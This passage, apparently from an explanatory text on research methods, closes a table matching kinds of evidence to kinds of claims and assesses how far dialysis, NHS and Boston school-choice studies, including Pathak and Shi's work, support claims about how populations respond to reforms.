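| Any of these, plus a survey checked against licence holders' behaviour | Two methods with different weaknesses agree, or disagree, about the people the law kept out. |
| A forecast published in advance, plus the result of the reform | The correction predicted this population's response to this reform. |

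The dialysis study supports the kind of claim in the fifth row, though its 59.1 percent figure also depends on the bell-curve assumption. The NHS study explains after the fact how a population responded to a reform, assuming that patients' weights stayed fixed. Only the Boston study comes close to supporting the kind of claim in the last row, and only after Pathak and Shi supplied its models with data on the actual applicants.

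A reform can change what people want, so the analyst would also have to ask people before it takes effect whether they already want the option.
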